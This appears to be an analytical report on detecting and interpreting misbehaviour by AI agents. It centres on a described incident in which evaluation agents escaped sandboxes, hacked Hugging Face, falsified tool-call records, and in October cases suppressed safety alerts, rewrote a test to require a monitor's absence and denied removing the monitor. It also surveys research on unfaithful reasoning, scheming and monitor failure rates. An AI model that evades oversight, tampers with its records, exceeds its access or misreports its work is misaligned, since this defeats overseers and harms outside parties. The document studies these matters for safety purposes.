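A replay also doesn't test the response. On 27 June a person with an accurate account of the message board let the run continue, and someone who receives a new monitor's alert could make the same decision. In August OpenAI said that the most severe alerts would page staff at any hour, but the October system pages them about evaluations only in working hours. Thirty hours of warning in the middle of the week would always include some working time, but a warning late on a Friday could have run out before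 Monday.

OpenAI probably counted the 30 hours from the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine beneath its sandbox and then got past the network controls. But agents were already back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 76 hours before the first leak. If OpenAI did count from 9 July, either the replayed monitor missed the earlier access or the replay didn't cover it.

The alert would have come too late for the Modal customer unless the real lead time was much longer than the published one. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code in that customer's workload at 08:30 on 9 July, 44 hours before anything leaked from Hugging Face.

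### The live alert of September

In September a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a human responder began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

This test is better evidence than the replay because nobody could tune the monitor to this escape beforehand, and a real person had to notice the alert. In July the agents took about 32 hours from regaining internet access to running code in a stranger's system, so an 18-minute response would have left plenty of time, though faster agents may leave less.

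One case can't give a detection rate, though. OpenAI chose to publish this one, and outsiders don't know how many similar escapes the system flagged late or missed. The system also raised the alarm after the model had escaped, and an alarm at that point is early only if the model hasn't yet done harm.

The September case is limited evidence for choosing between recording events and inferring intent, because the connection from an isolated environment to the internet was an event, and an ordinary network alarm might have caught it just as fast. The published account doesn't show how much the detection relied on the model's reasoning and how much on its actions. A fair comparison would run the same monitor on live traffic with and without access to the reasoning, and compare both results with those of a network alarm.

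### How much ordinary alerts could have done

| Signal | Time relative to the first leak from Hugging Face | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | About six weeks before | The leaders of the July response didn't know of the board or see its significance |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | About two weeks before | Traced it to the test and let the run continue |
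| Outage alert, 5 July | More than five days before | Closed the hole, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| New monitoring, in the replay | More than 30 hours before | Nothing, since the replay took place afterwards |
| Alert on identity-related calls, 19 July | More than eight days after | Investigated, and began stopping runs after five and a half hours |

Ordinary security monitoring produced the two earliest alerts in the table, and both preceded the breach by far more than the 30 hours in the replay. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. That is fair for 8 to 13 July, but less so for 27 June, when the monitoring worked and the people who saw its output decided to continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote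 "should have" in its blog post of the same day.

A stricter rule for handling alerts might have made a large difference. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wrote the rule for its new monitors, but it doesn't depend on reading a model's reasoning. Such a rule would have stopped the run of 27 June, because the responders had confirmed the alert. If staff had seen the alert of 19 July at once, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

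Simple event rules could also have provided some of the warnings that were missing in July. One rule would raise an alarm whenever a new administrator account appears on the package server. Agents created the first such account on 26 June, and by 20 July responders had 22 to remove. Another rule would flag any attempt to reach an outside address from an isolated run. The rebuilt server refused three such requests on 6 July, about 35 hours before one succeeded. OpenAI now also plans tripwires, which are typically planted items, such as a fake password, that nobody has an honest reason to use.

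Hindsight helps these rules as much as it helps the replay. Three refused requests are easy to pick out once the outcome is known, but a package server may refuse requests all day for ordinary reasons.

Stopping a run doesn't by itself prevent the next one. On 5 July OpenAI did far more than stop a run, yet the agents escaped again within three days. Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have helped most at that point, because it could have shown the responders that the agents were cooperating and would keep looking for ways out. Redwood Research found that many of the agents were working on tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and closing one hole in a server didn't fix those tasks.

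The case for reading intent is therefore strongest for the days after 8 July, when no event alert fired and the agents were writing down what they were doing. The replay supports that case, though only as far as a replay can, and the September alert makes it more believable that the system can work in practice. In the weeks before, a monitor could have made the danger harder to dismiss, but OpenAI already had enough evidence to stop and investigate. A port-sweep alert might have been enough warning if the staff on call had halted the run on 27 June and asked why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to one another.

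## Whether the record is complete and true

Investigators did not have a complete record of the July intrusion, even though OpenAI's timeline gives times to the minute. The agents' transcripts gave no times for individual actions, some seem to have stopped hours too early, and nearly a hundred contained falsified tool calls. An event log may miss an event, fail to identify who acted, contain entries that make no sense without their context, or contain false entries.

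*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains the best measurements of these problems. For this investigation, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on OpenAI to find and supply the data.

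### Events that nobody captured

A gap in a record is hard to see from the record itself, so an investigator needs a second record to compare it with, and here the message board could serve as one. An agent or its software posted every message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action that posted each one.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. The investigators drew a random sample of board messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the first set covered roughly 30% of the activity. The missing transcripts existed, but the first search had not found them. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any transcript from the right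 week that mentioned the board, which produced most of the final 1,300.

Wijk and colleagues repeated the check on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| What the search found | Messages | Is the agent in the dataset? | Is the action in the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
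| The exact action | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the agent that probably wrote the message | 6 | Yes | Not found |
| Neither | 1 | Not found | Not found |

The search identified the agent for 99 of the 100 messages, so the investigators concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. It found the action for 93 of the messages, so they estimated that a bit over 90% of the activity had been captured.

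A sample of 100 leaves some room for chance. If the dataset really covered the agents behind only 95% of messages, the probability of failing to identify one agent or none would be

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 0.037

or about 4%, so "over 95%" is fairly safe. The other figure is looser. With 93 successes in 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

Some of the missing actions have a known cause. Three messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their author's transcript had ended. Two others came from a stretch that the transcript lost when the agent's container (the closed environment it worked in) was reset. The reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. The board kept both messages because it was on a different machine, and the agent later noted in its reasoning that it had found messages of its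 own that it didn't remember sending.

The check can't find events missing from both sources. An agent that read the board but never wrote to it left no message to sample. Agents also communicated in other parts of the same server and shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on that server. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but didn't check it carefully. Both sources came from OpenAI, so comparing them is a good way to find accidental gaps but a weaker test for deliberate omissions. The investigators saw no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts.

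### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between, so it was hard to tell which agent discovered a technique and which copied it. To estimate the missing times, the investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They assumed the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

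Suppose agent-07's transcript had no times, but the agent checked the clock at 02:10:00 and again at 02:20:00, with 50 steps in between. If the deletion was step 36, its estimated time is

02:10:00 + (36 / 50) × 10 minutes = 02:17:12

which is three seconds later than the time in the log. The method works less well when steps differ greatly in length. If a single slow step after the deletion had taken eight of the ten minutes, the estimate would be nearly six minutes too late.

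Wijk and colleagues tested their time estimates in two ways. They hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 tool calls. The estimates were right to within seconds for the ten calls where the agent had learned the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which fell between such calls.

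The check on 20 calls is small, but its correct times came from outside the transcripts, which makes it the better test in one respect. The larger test mostly covers stretches where agents saw the time often. Its largest error was about nine hours, and times near the start or end of a run may also be off by hours. One falsified tool call appeared to date from before the board existed, which the investigators attributed to a mistake in the ordering, the timing or the classification. Their times are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

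### Many agents, one account

Even a complete log may not show which agent acted. OpenAI's technical report explains that many research workloads used the same credential for the package server by design. The agents needed it to install software, and they could use it to leave each other messages without exploiting any weakness. If agent-07 shared an account with 20 other agents, the log would show which account deleted the backups, but not which of the 21 agents had used it.

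OpenAI's network controls were supposed to address "insufficient attribution", among other risks. In early July the company removed the shared credential from new workloads, which closed one route to administrator rights. But that doesn't give each agent its own identity. One agent observed that anyone could post under any name on the rebuilt server's board.

The agents chose their own names, and at first the investigators couldn't tell from the messages alone whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident once they had the fuller set of transcripts, which let them trace almost any message to its author.

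The agents had trouble with attribution too. On 13 July one of them announced that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. Each published a public key, which others could use to check that later messages came from whoever held the matching private key, but nothing established who that was. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

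A company can do better by issuing a separate key to each agent at the start of a run and recording which run received it. The key then has to stay with that agent. In July the agents used real users' Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the internet. One agent chose a particular stolen credential to request access to a dataset because the account looked well established and so seemed more likely to get approval. Hugging Face's log could record that account correctly and still mislead anyone who assumed its owner made the request.

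### Entries that make no sense alone

The first message on the main board was the name of a folder:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The agent that wrote this folder name had concluded its task was impossible. It was supposed to exploit a particular bug, but the target program threw away whatever the bug produced. "No consumer" meant nothing else in the program used that output. Someone who found this line in a server log would see only that an agent had created a folder with a strange name. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were running on the same or similar models and working on similar tasks.

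Most entries on the board contained even less. About 87% of the 1.2 million were pieces of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489, but they inspected or ran far fewer.

To interpret the messages, Wijk and colleagues went back to the transcripts, which showed what an agent was doing when it wrote a message and how other agents reacted. An AI model picked out the most important messages in each stretch of transcript and summarised them in context. This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, many more than the board held. The investigators suspect that many of the extra messages appear only in the transcripts because agents tried to post them but couldn't, for example because they were too long.

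### Entries that are false

Many of the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and some learned to falsify the record of a tool call, misstating what they ran or what came back. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or over 7% of the set. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the recorded output was a test word that the recorded command couldn't have produced.

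The true number is probably somewhat higher. The AI search that found the 96 cases missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the board, and an earlier search for deception found none of the falsified calls. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They argue that the agents were far from able to falsify a record without leaving evidence, and that cases of intermediate severity should have turned up if agents had tried. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the search hadn't missed some of the crude cases.

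An investigator can look for signs of a false entry in the transcript itself. The agents had to take preparatory steps, which remained visible there and mark the point where the transcript becomes suspect. An investigator can also check whether a command had its expected effect. When one agent tested the falsification on a command that should have created a file, no file appeared. The same check would work on agent-07. If its transcript shows only that it listed the nightly folder, but the storage system shows that 31 files disappeared at that moment, something is wrong with the transcript.

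An agent can also attach a false description to a real event. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository with the note "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". A log of that submission would accurately record the change and the note, but the note is only the agent's account of what the change was for.

### Does OpenAI's statement conflict with this?

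In its technical report, published on the same day as the investigation, OpenAI says that its models tried to tamper with the records of their tool use, but that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts that contain falsified calls.

According to both reports, agents often changed or deleted log files inside their own containers, but these edits did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism produced. The investigators found no case up to 13 July in which an agent successfully changed an earlier transcript entry.

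The falsified calls are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, because those entries were already false when the system wrote them. The statement could still be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record that didn't contain the falsified calls, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent altered the logs after they were written. But the two claims conflict if the graders and monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators and OpenAI meant that those transcripts show what really ran.

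OpenAI's statement doesn't identify the logs. Wijk and colleagues guess that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs, which counts against there being a separate record. But in July OpenAI had no such model reading the transcripts and wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. Strictly speaking, then, no grader or monitor was in place to see a false entry when it was written.

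OpenAI had reviewed drafts of the investigators' report, so it probably knew about the falsified calls. That makes a narrow meaning more likely than an oversight, but it doesn't show which narrow meaning OpenAI had in mind. The company could settle this by comparing the investigators' transcripts of the 96 runs with the logs that its graders and monitors would have received.

### An intact entry and a true one

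The records from July differ in how far the agents could interfere with them:

| Record | How it was exposed to the agents | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Log files inside the container | Agents could edit them directly | Agents often edited or deleted them |
| Transcripts | A separate mechanism wrote them, but agents could falsify some of what it received | No successful later edits, but at least 96 transcripts with falsified calls |
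| Message board | It was on a server that agents eventually took over | Failed attempts to edit or delete messages, and none that succeeded |

Someone who relies on a record needs to know whether the agent could change it later or influence what went into it. The transcripts were well protected against later changes, but some of what went into them was false.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable, but it can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. In the toy chain for agent-07, the third entry was the deletion, with the number 909. Suppose the agent falsified that tool call, and the log received "agent-07 lists the nightly folder", with the number 214, instead. The third hash is then the last three digits of 7 × 848 + 214 = 6,150, which is 150. The fourth is the last three digits of 7 × 150 + 127 = 1,177, which is 177. The company sends the customer a note reading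 "four entries, 177". An auditor who recomputes the chain also gets 177 and doesn't detect the false entry, because nobody changed the log after it was recorded.

Records written outside the agent's reach, such as the storage provider's record of the deletion, are therefore more trustworthy than records made inside its environment. After July, OpenAI began adding sensors on the machines that host its agents and separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider cluster. In its report, OpenAI advises defenders to assume that models may attack the controls themselves, so the controls should be independent of one another.

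Agents can gain access within days to systems that were outside their reach. A sensor on the host machine provides good evidence until an agent takes control of that machine, as one did on 9 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough access to the cluster running its server to change messages fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but they had no transcripts from that day to check. Copying each message to a separate machine as it arrived would have left much less room for doubt.

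### Records too long to read

A complete and accurate record may still be too long for anyone to read. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens of English is very roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were only a million tokens, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

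The investigators had AI models do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The models were often unreliable, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was again too much to check in full. In practice, people read the passages that the models had selected and the summaries they had written.

Such a summary is an interpretation, even if every entry it cites is genuine, because someone has to decide what to look for, which cases count and which of them matter. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some of their earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. A reader who saw only one of these numbers might not realise how much it depended on the definition.

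The models also had trouble distinguishing messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts. This was sensible, but readers can't recover the distinction from the charts. A summary is easier to check if it links each claim to the entries behind it and states the criteria used to sort them, so that another reader can apply different criteria.

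The coverage estimate depended on an AI search. In the early set, a more thorough search raised the number of attack messages with a known author from three to six. Some of the seven actions that the later search couldn't find may therefore be in the transcripts.

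## Whether inferred intent is right

Suppose the transcript of agent-07 is complete and accurate, and an investigator concludes from it that the agent deleted the backups in order to get rid of them. No part of a model is labelled "purpose", so anyone checking this conclusion first needs to know what would make it true.

### What would the agent have done otherwise?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intent that a tester can use. An agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Someone who takes an umbrella only to stay dry will leave it at home when the whole route is indoors. If they still take it, staying dry can't have been their only reason.

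The formal version gives the agent a utility U, a number for how much it wants each result. The agent chose policy π. It intends the outcomes in a set Y if some other policy π' would have done at least as well once somebody fixed those outcomes at whatever π would have produced. In simplified notation:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π', with Y fixed as under π]

Y must also be minimal, which means that fixing only some of its outcomes would not be enough.

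To apply this to the backups, suppose that deleting the folder costs the agent 1 unit of effort. One possible agent values free space at 10 and cares about nothing else. Another values the loss of the backups at 10 and cares about nothing else. Each cell gives the utility of deleting the folder, then of leaving it alone:

| What somebody guarantees beforehand | Agent that wants space | Agent that wants the backups gone |
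|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 or 0, so it deletes | 9 or 0, so it deletes |
| Free space, by fitting a bigger disk | 9 or 10, so it leaves the folder | 9 or 0, so it deletes |
| Loss of the backups, because the files are already corrupt but still fill the disk | 9 or 0, so it deletes | 9 or 10, so it leaves the folder |

Both agents delete when there is no guarantee, which is why the log wasn't enough to tell them apart. With the guarantees, they make different choices, but only if they know about the guarantees. An agent that doesn't know the files are corrupt has no reason to change its choice.

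The rule about sets covers agents with two motives. If agent-07 values free space and the loss of the backups at 10 each, deleting the folder is worth 19. If only one outcome is guaranteed, leaving the folder is worth 10, so the agent still deletes it. A tester who tried one guarantee at a time would conclude that the agent intended neither outcome. If both are guaranteed, leaving the folder is worth 20, so the agent leaves it, which means it intended both.

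This definition is narrow. Under it, an agent that knew the backups were good but deleted them anyway because it needed the space did not intend their loss. The agent was indifferent to the loss, which may be just as bad for the customer.

The company can't rerun the night of 14 March, but it can put the same model version into copies of the situation and give some of them a bigger disk. If the agent deletes the folder in 90 of 100 copies with a full disk and in 8 of 100 with a bigger one, an intent to free space explains most of the deletions. Ward and colleagues show that their definition of intent can support this kind of inference from behaviour, for language models as well as simpler agents. The test measures what the model tends to do in such situations, and it assumes that the model doesn't notice it is being tested.

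### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

Monitors don't run such experiments on every action, so they rely on the agent writing down the reasons that affected its choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One kind of hint said that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, another put the answer in the question's metadata, and a third presented it as information from unauthorised access to a system.

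If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For hints about unauthorised access, which an overseer would most want to know about, the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

In another experiment, they trained models in environments with a deliberate loophole, where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

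These hints were very easy to use, though. A model doesn't need to write anything down to act on "the answer is A", so Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks doesn't apply here. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the hints were hard to use, and the models almost always wrote out their reasoning. Which result applies to agent-07 depends on its task. Planning a week-long intrusion is more like using the hard hints, and deleting a folder is more like using the easy ones.

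A model's reasoning can also contain a false reason, which is worse for an investigator than a missing one because it leaves no gap to notice. In *Thought Crime*, a 2025 study summarised in the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, researchers trained reasoning models on harmful behaviour with the chain of thought switched off, then switched it back on. Some of the resulting text was blunt ("I'll trick the user..."), but some contained harmless-sounding justifications for harmful acts.

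The chain of thought can still be informative even though it is incomplete. Suppose that 25% of hostile agents write down their aim, and that 0.1% of harmless agents write something that looks the same. Finding such a sentence multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.25 / 0.001 = 250. Not finding one multiplies them by 0.75 / 0.999, or about 0.75, which is a small change. An incriminating sentence is therefore strong evidence of hostility even if most hostile agents never write one, and a transcript without one is only weak evidence of innocence.

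### What training does to visible intent

Training can change those percentages by changing how much a model writes about its aims. In its March 2025 study, OpenAI penalised agents for writing about cheating, and the monitor then missed nearly all the cheating that remained.

In one example of the remaining cheating, the agent's reasoning is a plausible, slightly muddled discussion of why a counter in the program has the wrong value. The agent then replaces the test's check of that counter with a line that does nothing, so the test passes whatever the code does. A person who read only the reasoning would probably think the agent was debugging. The monitor in this experiment also saw only the reasoning, and one that saw the code change as well might well have caught the cheat.

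OpenAI's experiment doesn't quite establish its conclusion that penalising bad thoughts makes models "hide their intent", which is itself a claim about intent. Training strengthens whatever came before a high reward. If cheating runs lose points only when they contain words like "Let's hack", training will favour cheating without those words. The model need not be trying to conceal anything, though the monitor loses the same evidence either way. Ward's test would be to guarantee that nobody reads the reasoning and see whether the words come back.

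OpenAI's response is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, so that a monitor's verdict on the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. The policy dates back to at least 2024, when OpenAI wrote in its announcement of o1 that the model "must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form" (quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*). The drawback is that developers can see misbehaviour in the reasoning but shouldn't use that signal to train it away, though they can still close the loophole that the reasoning revealed.

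The policy has been hard to follow. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Even perfect compliance might not keep a model's reasoning revealing. *AI safety at the frontier* also covers November 2025 research on "feedback spillover", in which training that targets only a model's outputs makes its reasoning less revealing too. This is plausible because the same network produces both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may also start leaving it out of its reasoning.

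Developers face a related problem when they try to measure whether training has improved a model's intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, defining them as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. After the researchers taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But calling an action deliberate is a judgement about intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning. The drop may also partly reflect the model getting better at recognising tests.

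### A model that gives less away

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which makes clean transcripts even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

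OpenAI mostly obtained these results by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do but are weak evidence of what it tends to do on its own. In OpenAI's other tests, which looked at that tendency, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety limits.

A clean transcript is now weaker evidence that a run was not hostile. Suppose 60% of an older model's hostile runs contained an incriminating sentence, but only 20% of a newer model's do. A clean transcript would then reduce the odds of hostility to 0.4 times their previous value for the older model, but only to 0.8 times for the newer one. A monitor can therefore flag fewer of the newer model's runs even if that model's aims are no better.

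Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI and was a lead author of the argument for reading chains of thought, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitorability "has no good substitute now". The newsletter reports that Astra wrote about being in an evaluation much more often than its predecessor did. Since Astra writes less overall, it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. That would also weaken behavioural tests of intent, which work only if the model treats the situation as real. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

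### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong about nearly every agent it accuses, if bad runs are rare enough. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. A monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The monitor raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95, or about 0.9%, are real. Someone who hears that the monitor is "95% accurate" and treats an alert as near-proof of bad intent will be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

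A second check on the flagged runs can help a great deal. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the company acts only if both checks agree:

| Checks | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A second check that errs independently | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A second check that repeats half of the monitor's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

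The independent second check raises the share from under 1% to nearly half, and misses only about five more of the bad runs. Most of that gain disappears if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when both are similar language models reading the same transcript. If one mistakes permitted hacking in a security exercise for a real attack, the other probably will too.

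An outside record can show that a monitor misread what happened, but many false alarms about intent concern harmless actions that really took place. A network log will show that the agent contacted the server, but not that its intent was harmless. In such cases, a better second check may be to rerun the situation with the suspected goal already guaranteed, as in the example with the bigger disk. This is impractical for a million runs, but perhaps not for the few that remain after less demanding checks.

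The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate, which is the share of runs that are bad. In the coding sessions that Zhang studied, severe evasion of monitoring was far more common than in this example, at 1.9% in the public part of the data. At that rate, the same monitor would raise 18,050 real alerts and 9,810 false ones in a million runs, so about 65% of its alerts would be real. But the 1.9% estimate came from AI judges, which also raise false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, those errors alone would account for about half of the 1.9%.

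That figure covers agents that weakened monitoring for any reason. The share that did so *in order to* escape it must be smaller, but nobody seems to know by how much. Published incidents don't help much. In September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six case reports, but it warned readers not to take them as evidence of how often models misbehave, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*.

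### Two accounts of why agents attacked Hugging Face

Competent people who agree that an alert is real can still disagree about the motive. OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the cybersecurity evaluations. According to the report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks, and broke in to get them.

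Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automated scorer worked, not at stealing answers. They reason that the agents already had the answers. To pass a task in ExploitGym, an agent must submit a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a successful hack. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any of their tasks.

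They didn't think this would be enough. From the published paper about the test, they had gathered that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had got the flag through the intended weakness. They called such a scorer "causal", and an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched this check on, so submitting the flag would have been enough.

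Ward's definition fits this case unusually well because the agents were already guaranteed their flags without attacking anyone. About 700 of them took part in the attack anyway, so getting flags was not the reason. Their earlier work also supports this conclusion. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into replacing the target software or tampering with the logs or grading.

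OpenAI's account may still be partly right. On 8 July, agents were asking one another for public material about the exercises on Hugging Face, which looks like a search for solutions. A solution also includes more than a flag, and a worked example of the intended hack could have satisfied the check the agents imagined, at least for tasks that had one. The impossible tasks could have no such example, so agents working on them had more reason to study the scorer. The motive may well have changed between 8 and 11 July, or differed between agents.

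Looking for one motive in each agent may also be a mistake. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of its work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received a task that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. An agent that decoded a file for another may have had no view about the scorer.

The two accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass. OpenAI also describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits cheating the scorer better than solving the exercises. The difference affects how to prevent the behavior. If agents were looking for answers, developers should keep answers out of reach, but if they were trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood, it would help more to remove the impossible tasks and train models not to pursue a passing score by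 any means available.

The investigators' reading has more specific evidence behind it and seems to explain the attack itself better. But it depends on AI models that read most of the transcripts for them, and Wijk and colleagues warn that these models often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. This is a serious problem when judging motive. If agent-07 writes "old copies" forty times, a model that adopts its viewpoint may report that the agent removed some old copies, without addressing whether the agent believed they were old copies.

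A second AI analyst might not catch the error, because it would read the same forty mentions. It might help to ask one analyst to argue that the agent was hostile and another that it was confused, since at least one would then have a reason to question the agent's wording. People can also check the original text, as the investigators did for important passages. Outsiders can check less of the original text, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators had to paraphrase other passages.

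### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which it knows in some detail what its agents did but can't explain why they did it. Both began as ordinary engineering work inside the company.

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback on Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post any messages there. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the job stopped after the agent had processed 82 messages, because the misalignment monitor couldn't save its findings to a database. The researcher told the agent to change the storage location and run the job again, and the agent handed this work to a subagent.

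An agent that took a "no messages" rule to cover safety alerts may not have simply misread it, judging by the sequence of events in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The agent first decided, correctly, that the rule did not cover automatic alerts, and its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the agent changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The subagent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts and made suppression a condition for saving any result. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true.

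On 6 October a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from a reference version of the code. Another agent had warned Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it told the subagent only to retain monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Astra and the subagent then treated that phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required its absence.

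Astra knew that the new code left out the monitor, and in its reasoning, it treated this as a good result. It didn't mention the omission in its report to the user. When the user asked directly, Astra denied having removed the monitor. In Mynavi News's version, Astra said it hadn't removed the monitoring system *in operation*, which might be technically defensible if it referred to a different system, but OpenAI classes the answer as false.

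OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither case reached OpenAI's top severity level, so the system did not automatically stop either run. The code changes, the instructions and Astra's denial are on record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken the safeguards.

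That describes the justification the agents wrote down, but an agent can produce a justification for a result it was already pursuing. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the models followed instructions too zealously or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) mentions a version of the first explanation, which OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents may have been too determined to finish the job.

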